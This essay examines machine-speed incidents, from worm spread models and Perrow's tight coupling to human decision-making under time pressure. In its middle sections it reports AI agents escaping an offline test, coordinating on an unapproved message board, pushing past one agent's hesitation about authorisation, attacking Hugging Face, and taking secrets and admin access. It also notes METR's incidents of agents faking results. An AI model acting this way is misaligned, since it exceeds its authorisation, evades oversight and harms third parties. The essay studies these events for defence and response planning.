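# Machine-speed incidents and the limits of human crisis decision-making

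## What a machine-speed incident is and where response time goes

A machine-speed incident is one whose main harm occurs faster than the people responsible can detect it, decide and act. Such incidents arise wherever automatic systems act on one another without waiting for a person, including on computer networks, in power grids, in software that a firm updates on millions of machines at once, and in financial markets. In the flash crash of 2010, for example, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, but AI has made it more pressing because attackers now use AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* reports that these agents adapt to resistance, sometimes within minutes.

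The best-measured early case is Slammer, also called Sapphire, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine with no human help). It began to spread among computers running Microsoft's database software at about 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson et al., 2003) reconstructs its growth from network traffic. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 in all. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many were filtering out the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise. The filters relieved network congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every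 vulnerable machine had been infected long before.

The definition compares two durations and sets no fixed number of seconds, so the same event can be machine-speed for one organisation and manageable for another. The Code Red worm of 2001 doubled every 37 minutes and infected about 360,000 machines in some fourteen hours. A well-staffed operations room might have caught it midway, but the people who had to act were system administrators at thousands of separate sites. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded from the episode that administrators cannot routinely intervene in less than 24 hours, so Code Red was a machine-speed incident for those administrators.

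*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, gives a practical test that compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time the alert and the stop mechanism need under a realistic workload, with several agents running at once. The test should use the shortest time because a response that is only fast enough for the average incident will come too late for faster ones.

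Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes that the category is useful in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026). He argues that automated attacks have been normal since the Morris worm of 1988, that security vendors now sell "machine speed" as a novelty, and that prevention defeats even the fastest attack without any AI. He is right about the history, and Slammer supports his case because it used a weakness discovered the previous July, for which Microsoft had already released a patch. But tens of thousands of machines lacked that patch. After Code Red, most sites took sixteen days to remove the underlying weakness, and thousands had not done so after six weeks. Prevention beats reaction where people have carried it out, but response time still matters for everything they have missed.

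### Detection, decision, execution

Response time runs from the start of an incident to an effective action, and it has three stages. Detection lasts until a person or instrument recognises that something is wrong. Decision lasts until a person or body with the power to act has chosen an action and ordered it. Execution lasts until the action takes effect. Writers draw the boundaries in different places. In the quarantine study, Moore and colleagues add up the time taken to detect the incident, pass the information to every participant, and activate the defence. They include no time for a decision because the defence they imagine is a machine that needs nobody's consent. An institution that needs consent has to add the time it takes to get it.

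The stages of an incident can differ greatly in length. When intruders broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) in September 2026, its team took 19 minutes to detect them, 19 hours to prepare a first response and 9 more hours to contain the attack, according to the Russian-language news report *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026). Detection took about one percent of the total, which was a little over 28 hours. The 19 hours probably include some preparation for execution as well as decision-making, so the split between those two stages is rough, but detection was not the bottleneck under any split.

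This is why the specialists cited in the report want defenders to time each stage separately instead of quoting a single figure for speed. An older rule of thumb, known as 1-10-60, did set separate targets of one minute to detect a threat, ten to investigate it and sixty to remove it, but according to the same report, attacks are now too fast for it. The rule allots most of the time to removal, so a team that already detects threats within a minute would save only seconds by buying better sensors.

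When nobody has to be persuaded to act, the bottleneck moves to carrying out the response. *AIR* (2026), a paper on automated incident response for AI agents, timed a system in which software both confirms an incident and repairs it. Confirming an incident took a small fraction of the agent's running time. Containment and recovery typically took about as long as the agent's own work, because restoring an environment requires a series of operations in it.

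In the organisations that handle most incidents, the slow part of the response is usually still human. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes the problem using the military's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). It argues that AI tools can cut the time spent observing and orienting to nearly nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision.

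### How harm grows while the response is on its way

The damage a slow response allows depends on how the harm grows. If it doubles every *d* minutes and the response takes *R* minutes, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) before the response takes effect. For example, if an incident begins with one compromised machine and the number doubles every five minutes, a one-hour response allows twelve doublings, leaving 4,096 machines compromised, while a five-minute response leaves two.

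Under this model a saved minute has the same value whichever stage it comes from, and every five minutes saved halve the final harm. The stages differ only in how many minutes there are to save. Take an hour made up, for illustration, of 10 minutes of detection, 40 of decision and 10 of execution:

| Change | Response time | Growth of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 4,096 times |
| Detection becomes instant | 50 minutes | 1,024 times |
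| Decision takes half as long | 40 minutes | 256 times |
| Decision becomes instant | 20 minutes | 16 times |

Even with perfect detection, the harm grows to a thousand times its initial size. Halving the decision time would reduce the harm more than perfect detection does, and making the decision instantly would reduce it far more.

Some harm accumulates at a constant rate instead of compounding, as when a faulty automatic system does the same amount of damage every minute. The total then grows in proportion to the response time, so a one-hour response lets through twelve times as much harm as a five-minute one. If the harm doubled every five minutes, it would let through 2,048 times as much. Steady harm can still outpace people if the rate is high. A Microsoft post on responding to AI incidents describes a gap in a safety classifier, the filter that screens an AI system's output, that lets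 out thousands of harmful items before a human reviewer sees the first. But because a faster response reduces steady harm only in proportion to the time saved, the argument for taking risks to save a few minutes is weaker.

Nor can doubling go on for ever. Apply the formula to Slammer, with *d* at 8.5 seconds and *R* at one hour, and the growth factor has 128 digits, for a worm that had something like 75,000 machines to infect. Epidemiologists deal with this through a model that Moore and colleagues borrowed for worms. If *i* is the fraction of targets already hit and β the rate at which each infected machine reaches others, then

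di/dt = β·i·(1 − i)

While *i* is small, the last term is close to 1 and the harm doubles every ln 2/β. As targets run out, that term shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The curve is S-shaped and steepest when half the targets are gone.

Because infections follow an S-shaped curve, the effect of a delay depends on when it occurs. Early on, a minute's delay adds few infections immediately but multiplies later infections. Around the middle, each minute adds many. After that, another day's delay makes little difference to the spread, and Slammer's filters arrived at this stage. Starting from one machine, the worm could have reached 65,000 in sixteen doublings, which would have taken under two and a half minutes at the initial rate, but congestion from its own traffic slowed the later growth. A set of slides on the worm, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, puts the time available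 to respond at between 30 seconds and one minute.

The time defenders have also depends on how they respond. In the quarantine simulations, which assumed a defence installed everywhere, a Code Red-like worm infected less than one percent of vulnerable machines if defenders could filter out its signature within two hours. If they could only block infected machines by address, they had 20 minutes, because each newly infected machine needed its own block. With the signature filter, they had 18 minutes against a worm that probed for victims ten times as fast, and two minutes against one that probed a hundred times as fast.

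These calculations model the internet of 2001 and are generous to the defence. When Moore and colleagues confined the filter to the hundred best-connected internet providers, it still covered 99.7 percent of the routes between affected networks. But the worm with ten times Code Red's probing rate got through on the remaining 0.3 percent and reached at least 18 percent of the machines, however quickly the defence reacted.

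The simulations also show why planning for the typical case goes wrong. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55 percent of its targets on average, but about 80 percent in the unluckier runs, where a few early hits had given it a head start. In the first minutes, responders do not know whether they face a typical outbreak or one of these faster ones.

### Tight coupling

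The doubling time depends partly on the system in which the incident happens. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the standard account of why some systems leave no time to respond. He called them tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between one step and the next. According to *Accidents, Normal*, processing in such a system cannot wait, the steps run in one fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff. The only buffers are those designed into the system. In a university, by contrast, somebody else can take an absent teacher's class, and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

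In a cascade, each part that fails shifts load onto others until they fail too. Cascades are fast in tightly coupled systems, which have little slack to hold the extra load. Slack gives people time to reroute the load or shut something down in an orderly way. Without it, the load reaches the next part immediately, and that part fails as soon as the load exceeds its limit. The time between failures then depends on physics or software, and nobody can call a time-out, as an article from the Rotman School of Management puts it.

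Perrow's second variable, complexity, lengthens the time operators need to respond. He called a system complex when its parts can interact in ways that neither designers nor operators expected. At Three Mile Island four failures coincided, each of which the operators could easily have handled alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by doing what their training prescribed. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credits a newcomer's insight, some two hours into the accident, with saving the rest. Coupling shortens the time available, and Perrow expected systems that are both complex and tightly coupled to have accidents that nobody can prevent.

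Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's account of why tightly coupled systems fail but reject his conclusion that accidents in them are inevitable. Their counterexample is air traffic control, which designers deliberately made less tightly coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with few, controlled handovers, and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers had time to correct a mistake before it mattered. Perrow himself cites air traffic control as a system that became less tightly coupled, so the two sides disagree less about whether loosening works than about how often people will accept the loss of efficiency, which Perrow stresses. Dulac and colleagues think simpler, looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though they support this with examples rather than a count of cases.

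### Where the human stands

Institutions that cannot loosen the system have to decide where to put the people. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes three arrangements that military writers use, which also apply well beyond weapons. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for a person's input before continuing. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts and nobody can intervene, so people control it only through rules they set beforehand. One system can use different arrangements for different functions, as when a passenger picks the destination of a car that steers itself.

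Each arrangement puts the decision stage in a different place. An approver adds decision time to every action, good or bad. A watcher adds none until something goes wrong, but then has to notice the problem, judge it and reach the switch while the machine keeps acting. With rules written in advance, the decision is made before the incident, when there is time for it, and takes no time during the incident. But the rules will also be applied in cases their author never imagined, including false trips, in which an automatic protection acts when there is no real danger.

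Armed forces accepted this trade long ago for one narrow purpose, defending against attacks that come with too little warning for a person to respond in time. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have a supervised automatic mode for such attacks. The supervisor can hardly judge each shot but can still switch off the weapon if it begins to malfunction. The US directive on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2023) annotated, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that allows more than one of these arrangements.

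Requiring human approval does not guarantee that a person is making the decision. The piece in The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems while American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them, often without the skill to understand what they were entering. Its author expects the same problem when people approve an AI system's output faster than they can check it. The approval step then still adds delay but no longer provides protection. This is an opinion piece based on a handful of cases, and it acknowledges that human reviewers do catch errors in some settings. But it draws attention to whether reviewers had enough time to say no, which a count of approvals will miss.

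*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether a person can oversee AI agents in real time when many of them interact at superhuman speed, and adds that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not be effective against them. Rollbacks also cannot help when an action is irreversible.

Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need central authority, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But he thought complex systems need decisions made locally, since only the operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He found no clear way to have both without massive redesign.

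### Six responses to the gap

Under any arrangement, most of the work has to be done before the incident. The London policy institute Chatham House judges that improvising the entire response to an AI crisis would probably take too long. Institutions in other fields had already reached the same conclusion about their own emergencies, and their approaches fall into six types.

- Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that stop or slow activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit.
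- Power grids disconnect lines, generators or customers automatically, so that a fault in one place does not bring down the rest.
- Software operators use rollback, which returns a system to its last known working version, often before anyone knows what went wrong.
- Nuclear-armed states have squeezed the decision itself into minutes, with rehearsed procedures for a leader who receives warning of an attack.
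- Some organisations grant authority in advance, so that named responders, or machines under stated conditions, can act without fresh approval.
- Bank regulators borrow time from the calendar, and deal with a failing bank over a weekend while markets and branches are closed.

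## How fast recent AI incidents ran and when people noticed

In 2026 AI agents broke into several real organisations, usually on behalf of criminals or state-backed hackers, though in the best-documented case nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Victims, investigators and security companies have published enough timings to estimate, at least roughly, how long action, detection, decision and containment each took. Some of the attacks ran at machine speed, but the one on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly did not. People in the field still often claim that such attacks outrun human responders, and Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) warned that AI-driven attack tools operate at machine speed.

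### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether its models can break into software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they reached the internet and then Hugging Face's servers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

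The times below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day, and Hugging Face's forensic timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
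| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action in Hugging Face's timeline |
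| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring alert reaches OpenAI about unusual activity on its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers over nearly 108 hours, an average of about 160 an hour for the whole group. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for the busiest day, 11 July, or about five a minute. The security company CrowdStrike estimates that AI agents can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. Hundreds of agents together seem to have worked well below that pace, though the comparison is loose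 because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. The agents caused some of the delay themselves by waiting while another prepared its next step and, at times, by blocking one another's queues.

The agents decided quickly, though. When one paused over whether the attack was authorised, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message, and of the 533 active on it during the attack, over 90 percent soon joined in. By the morning of 12 July, activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply, and nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a lack of useful results and partly to many agents' runs having ended, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified.

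According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruders had access to Hugging Face's live systems for two and a half days, from Saturday until the company cut them off on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face credits AI-assisted monitoring with the first detection but does not give the time in its disclosure. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old system did not do so that weekend. If so, a page on Saturday morning would have given a responder most of two days to limit the damage.

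Once Hugging Face's staff were investigating, they used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters rejected the material because it looked like an attack, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

### OpenAI's missed chances to stop

The first alert reached OpenAI two weeks before the attack. On 27 June responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In late May, another team had seen agents use a message board and reach the internet. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders handling it did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. Their staff rebuilt the service,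 which wiped the board as a side effect, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, new agents had built another board.

The delay in June was therefore in deciding what to do, because staff had already detected the behaviour and traced its source. Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the July attack, which came from runs that OpenAI started later. But seriously investigating why supposedly isolated agents were writing to one another might have delayed the restart. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or end a run when its models misbehave.

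Detection also failed after the restart. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, but another alert did not prompt an investigation until eleven days later, when the attack on Hugging Face was already over. That alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. It concerned internal accounts, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. While people were investigating and deciding, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's cloud store (14:43), took full control of a machine in its cloud (15:59) and created an administrator account (16:48). OpenAI's published times do not show how long the investigation and the decision each took.

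Containment took ten days from the alert. In the first hours of 20 July responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. That day they also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had shut down the whole model family's workloads by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version of the family, which it had identified only after the main shutdown.

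All these response times rest on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues list OpenAI's investigation as outside their scope. CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. The account is unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it.

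### Attacks that took minutes

Security companies often measure attack speed by breakout time, the time from an intruder's first entry to their move to other machines. CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, when the average was 1 hour 58 minutes. Its latest average is 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The average covers intrusions in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the fourfold drop is due to AI. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, says the measure no longer reflects reality, and the company is discussing what should replace it.

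Other published times use different start and end points. The Microsoft cases below come from Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes*. The FBI's figure comes from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). The rest come from the same Russian-language report as CrowdStrike's figures.

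| Publisher | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First entry | Move to other machines | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| Palo Alto Networks | First entry | Data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest cases |
| Amazon | Start of an attack on a decoy | End of the attack | 12 minutes 42 seconds, one case |
| Microsoft, 5 November | Search for leaked credentials | Theft of cloud secrets | 5 minutes, one case |
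| Microsoft, 1 December | First detected activity | Query of customer records | 7 minutes, one case |
| FBI | First targeting | Privileged access | Under 3 hours, some intrusions |

The five-minute case has attracted the most attention. An agent searched public code on the code-sharing site GitHub and found an application's leaked credential. It signed in with the credential and began copying data from the cloud vault where the victim kept its secrets. When a batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong software version, the agent had a corrected batch working about 28 seconds later. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes that a security team that answered the alarm within a five-minute target might find the data already taken. The article also cautions that this is a single case and doesn't show how long such intrusions normally take.

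Microsoft's second case involved an internet provider. The intruders planted programs on three more of its servers within 13 minutes of the first detected activity. Microsoft believes an AI attack framework helped with parts of the operation, but the evidence does not establish that the AI ran it alone. The attackers' rapid changes of method and duplicated effort left a large trail that monitoring tools can look for.

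Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack on a Microsoft cloud customer in which intruders spent about 15.5 hours exploring the victim's systems through one compromised application account. They then used another to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were lost. Seven minutes was too short for a committee to meet, but anyone who had noticed the more than 300 successful operations during the exploration would have had hours to revoke the intruders' access. Locks and deletion protection already in place blocked some of the deletions without a human decision.

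### The Dutch vulnerability institute

The clearest case of slow decision-making seems to be DIVD, the Dutch institute whose figures of 19 minutes, 19 hours and 9 hours illustrated the three stages of a response. The attack began on 21 September through two unknown flaws in the institute's helpdesk software. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the agent went from an ordinary account to full control of the system in seconds. DIVD's staff, most of them volunteers, called the attack loud and very messy. They saw the agent spoil its own attempt to intercept traffic by guessing passwords at the same time. They noticed the intrusion in less time than CrowdStrike's average attacker needs to reach a second machine.

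The 19 hours that followed may overstate how long DIVD took to act. Xataka's *La IA está rompiendo todas las barreras de la ciberseguridad* reports that the institute blocked access to its systems as soon as staff noticed something odd. If that is right, someone decided on a first protective step much earlier, and the 19 hours measure how long it took to prepare a fuller response. The dates are also somewhat uncertain. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, dates the first notice to 24 September, but the case list kept by DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, shows a file opened on 22 September.

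Earlier choices largely determined what happened in the meantime. DIVD had divided its network into separate parts, and it credits that division and its responders with keeping the intruders from going deeper. The attackers still took data, including volunteers' email addresses.

### Whether the attacks outran people

In the cases that lasted minutes, people were too slow once the attack had begun, and faster meetings would not have helped. Hugging Face had a weekend to respond, and its delay was probably in detection. OpenAI decided not to act on an early alert, then detected nothing for eleven days. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, citing the security company Barracuda, describes another long case in which an agent compromised about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it. AI attacks therefore moved too fast for people during particular bursts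 of harm, but for most of the hours in the longer incidents, a person who had noticed and been willing to stop the activity could have made a difference.

Even the five-minute theft could have been prevented, because the agent needed a credential that somebody had already left in public code and the owner could have cancelled it beforehand. Deleting it from the code would not have been enough, because the old versions remain. When GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, planted nine of them in a test repository, an agent recovered eight, including one that GitGuardian had removed in the next revision. The agent began looking within 13 seconds, but the model declined to use what it found.

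Organisations also take weeks to repair flaws. The median time they took to fix a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting rose from 32 days to 43 in 2026, according to Verizon, the US telecoms company. Microsoft's annual security report, as covered in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw to a working attack at well below 24 hours. Other research found a much longer average of 44 days in 2025 between public disclosure and the first attempt at exploitation. These studies measure different things, so the first two figures cannot simply be subtracted from each other.

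Fast activity does not always cause fast harm. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* describes an automated password-guessing campaign in October that produced more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. Microsoft observed no successful logins from it. The hackers gained privileged access to several organisations by other means, though most of their attempts across the wider campaign failed.

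Most of the numbers on attack speed come from companies that sell security. It is the main business of CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and GitGuardian, and Microsoft and Amazon sell it alongside the cloud services under attack. These companies see far more intrusions than anyone else, so there may be no better source, but they choose which cases to publish, and readers can learn little about typical attacks from the fastest ones. Governments offer some independent support for the general trend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, and that many exploited familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. The FBI's figure of three hours is much longer than Microsoft's five minutes, but the two cover different parts of an attack.

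The published cases are a selected sample. A theft in five minutes makes news, while an attack that a routine control blocked usually does not, so AI attacks look faster and more successful than they are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants the companies to track such incidents systematically, so the 44 are a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate. Xataka also mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted that their agents breached other systems, some of them belonging to the Australian government, but it gives no times from which to reconstruct the response. Published detection times also make detection look quicker than it is, because an intrusion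 that nobody has noticed yet has no detection time to publish.

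## How people and committees decide under time pressure

After someone notices an incident, deciding how to respond adds further delay. People at OpenAI and the Dutch vulnerability institute took hours or longer to decide. An experienced person working alone can often choose an action in seconds, and psychologists know a fair amount about when to trust that choice. Committees are much slower, mainly because their members have to meet and understand the problem before they can start to choose.

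### How experienced people decide in seconds

The standard account comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, whose team interviewed fire commanders in 1985. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents, most of them unusual. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. The commanders estimated that they made 78 percent of these decisions in under a minute. The researchers judged that in 61 percent of them a life was in danger or the commander was about to lose control of the fire.

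The team found signs that commanders had compared options in fewer than 12 percent of the decisions, though it had expected them to weigh at least two. In 127 of the 156 decisions, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew how to respond. Many commanders did not think they had made a decision, and the interviewers had to suggest alternatives that a foolish novice might have considered.

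Klein called this the recognition-primed decision model. The commander matches the scene to a type of fire he knows, based on what he can see, what he wants to achieve and what is probably driving the fire. From this he knows what to expect next and thinks of a few usual actions, starting with the most typical. He imagines carrying out the first one and orders it if it works. If it almost works, he adjusts it, and if it fails, he moves on to the next. Because he considers the options one at a time, he nearly always has an action ready when he has to act.

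One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging from the supports of a sign. He thought of the standard harness, pictured his crew turning her over to put it on, and rejected it as too dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason and could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and decided to use one. The whole decision took less than a minute. The belt was too big and the woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

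The researchers set out to learn how commanders decided. They estimated how long the decisions took but did not score whether they were right. The study relied on what commanders remembered, sometimes years later, and the researchers coded answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute.

Failing to recognize a situation can also guide a decision. In one house fire, an officer sprayed water on what looked like the source, but the water had less effect than it should have, and the house was oddly hot and quiet. He had no idea what was going on, so he ordered his crew out. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. He only needed to see that the scene matched nothing he knew, because leaving was safe whatever the explanation. People who run AI systems can respond this way only if the system has a safe state, meaning they can stop it without understanding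 the problem and without new harm building up.

### When quick judgement deserves trust

Laboratory psychologists take a less favorable view of fast decisions. Klein and colleagues found only three earlier studies relevant to time pressure. In two, training in formal decision methods helped people who had enough time but showed no sign of helping those who were rushed. In the third, time pressure made people worse at applying their own rules. Hurried people therefore seem to fall back on the first answer that comes to mind.

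The first answer that comes to mind can be wrong even when it would be easy to check. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, but about half the students at the most selective American universities gave a wrong intuitive answer, as did about 90 percent at less selective ones. Numbers that people have just heard also influence their estimates. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 will estimate an average price perhaps $35,000 higher than people first asked about $30,000, and they will deny that the question influenced them. The first guess at how many machines an intruder has reached could easily influence an incident team's later estimates in the same way.

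The puzzles show what happens when people skip the check, and time pressure gives people another reason to skip it. None of the people who did the puzzles were under time pressure, so the results don't show how often hurried experts go wrong.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of experts, expected to disagree when they wrote their 2009 article but found that they mostly did not. They agree that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to give reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers lack reliable cues, however long they practise. Kahneman and Klein add that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition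 is sound, since a lucky guesser can feel as sure as a real expert.

Experienced professionals can also lack expertise in some situations their job covers. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, a fire they have had no chance to learn about. London's firefighters faced an unfamiliar fire at Grenfell Tower in 2017, in which 72 people died. The usual advice to residents of a burning tower block was to stay in their flats, because the walls and floors are supposed to contain a fire, but this fire climbed the outside of the building. The public inquiry found that commanders could and should have dropped the advice between 01:30 and 01:50, but they did so only at 02:47. The early commanders were experienced, but nobody had prepared them for a building that failed in this way, and they seem to have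 treated it as the wrong type of fire.

### Whether a new kind of AI incident meets the conditions

Much of what AI agents do in an incident resembles what human intruders do, such as stealing leaked passwords and exploiting unpatched flaws. Security staff see many intrusions and often learn fairly soon whether they judged one correctly, so an experienced responder's instinct to cancel a credential or disconnect a server is probably worth following even if the intruder is a new kind of program.

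Experience helps less with the parts of an incident that are new. Before July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had practised responding to hundreds of supposedly isolated agents that recruited one another through a message board. Responders could not have known from experience why the agents were doing this or whether stopping one run would end it. A new model may also behave differently from the last, so cues people learned on one can mislead them on the next.

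The feedback was just as poor. After OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a run in June, the company took more than three weeks to learn what agents could do with such a message board. A fire commander who misjudges a roof usually finds out much sooner. So the unfamiliar parts of a first-of-its-kind AI incident meet neither condition, and a responder's skill at the familiar parts could make him too confident about the rest.

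Responders may also get less practice as AI takes over routine work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise agents approve one request after another until they stop paying attention, and gradually lose the skills they would need to step in. This position paper draws mainly on older automation research and early studies of people using AI, including programmers with coding agents, so it is not direct evidence about incident teams. But the mechanism is plausible, because if software handles the small incidents, people will face only the large, unusual ones, with little practice.

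Replacing the person with a trained algorithm does not solve the problem. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which algorithms beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. They also say an algorithm needs, among other things, a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A new kind of incident meets neither requirement. Responders can then rely only on their preparation and on actions that do not depend on the right diagnosis, such as stopping the run.

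### Flight 1549 and the cost of 35 seconds

Even skilled people need time to understand what has happened. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The plane never climbed above about 3,060 feet. The captain landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the birds struck, and everyone on board survived.

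The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, tested whether the captain could have returned to an airport by having pilots try it in a simulator that reproduced the conditions of the flight. The pilots, who had been fully briefed, turned immediately and landed successfully in eight of 15 usable attempts: five of seven at one LaGuardia runway, two of six at another, and one of two at Teterboro airport in New Jersey. The investigators then made one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise how much thrust they had lost and choose what to do. That run, to the LaGuardia runway with the best record, failed.

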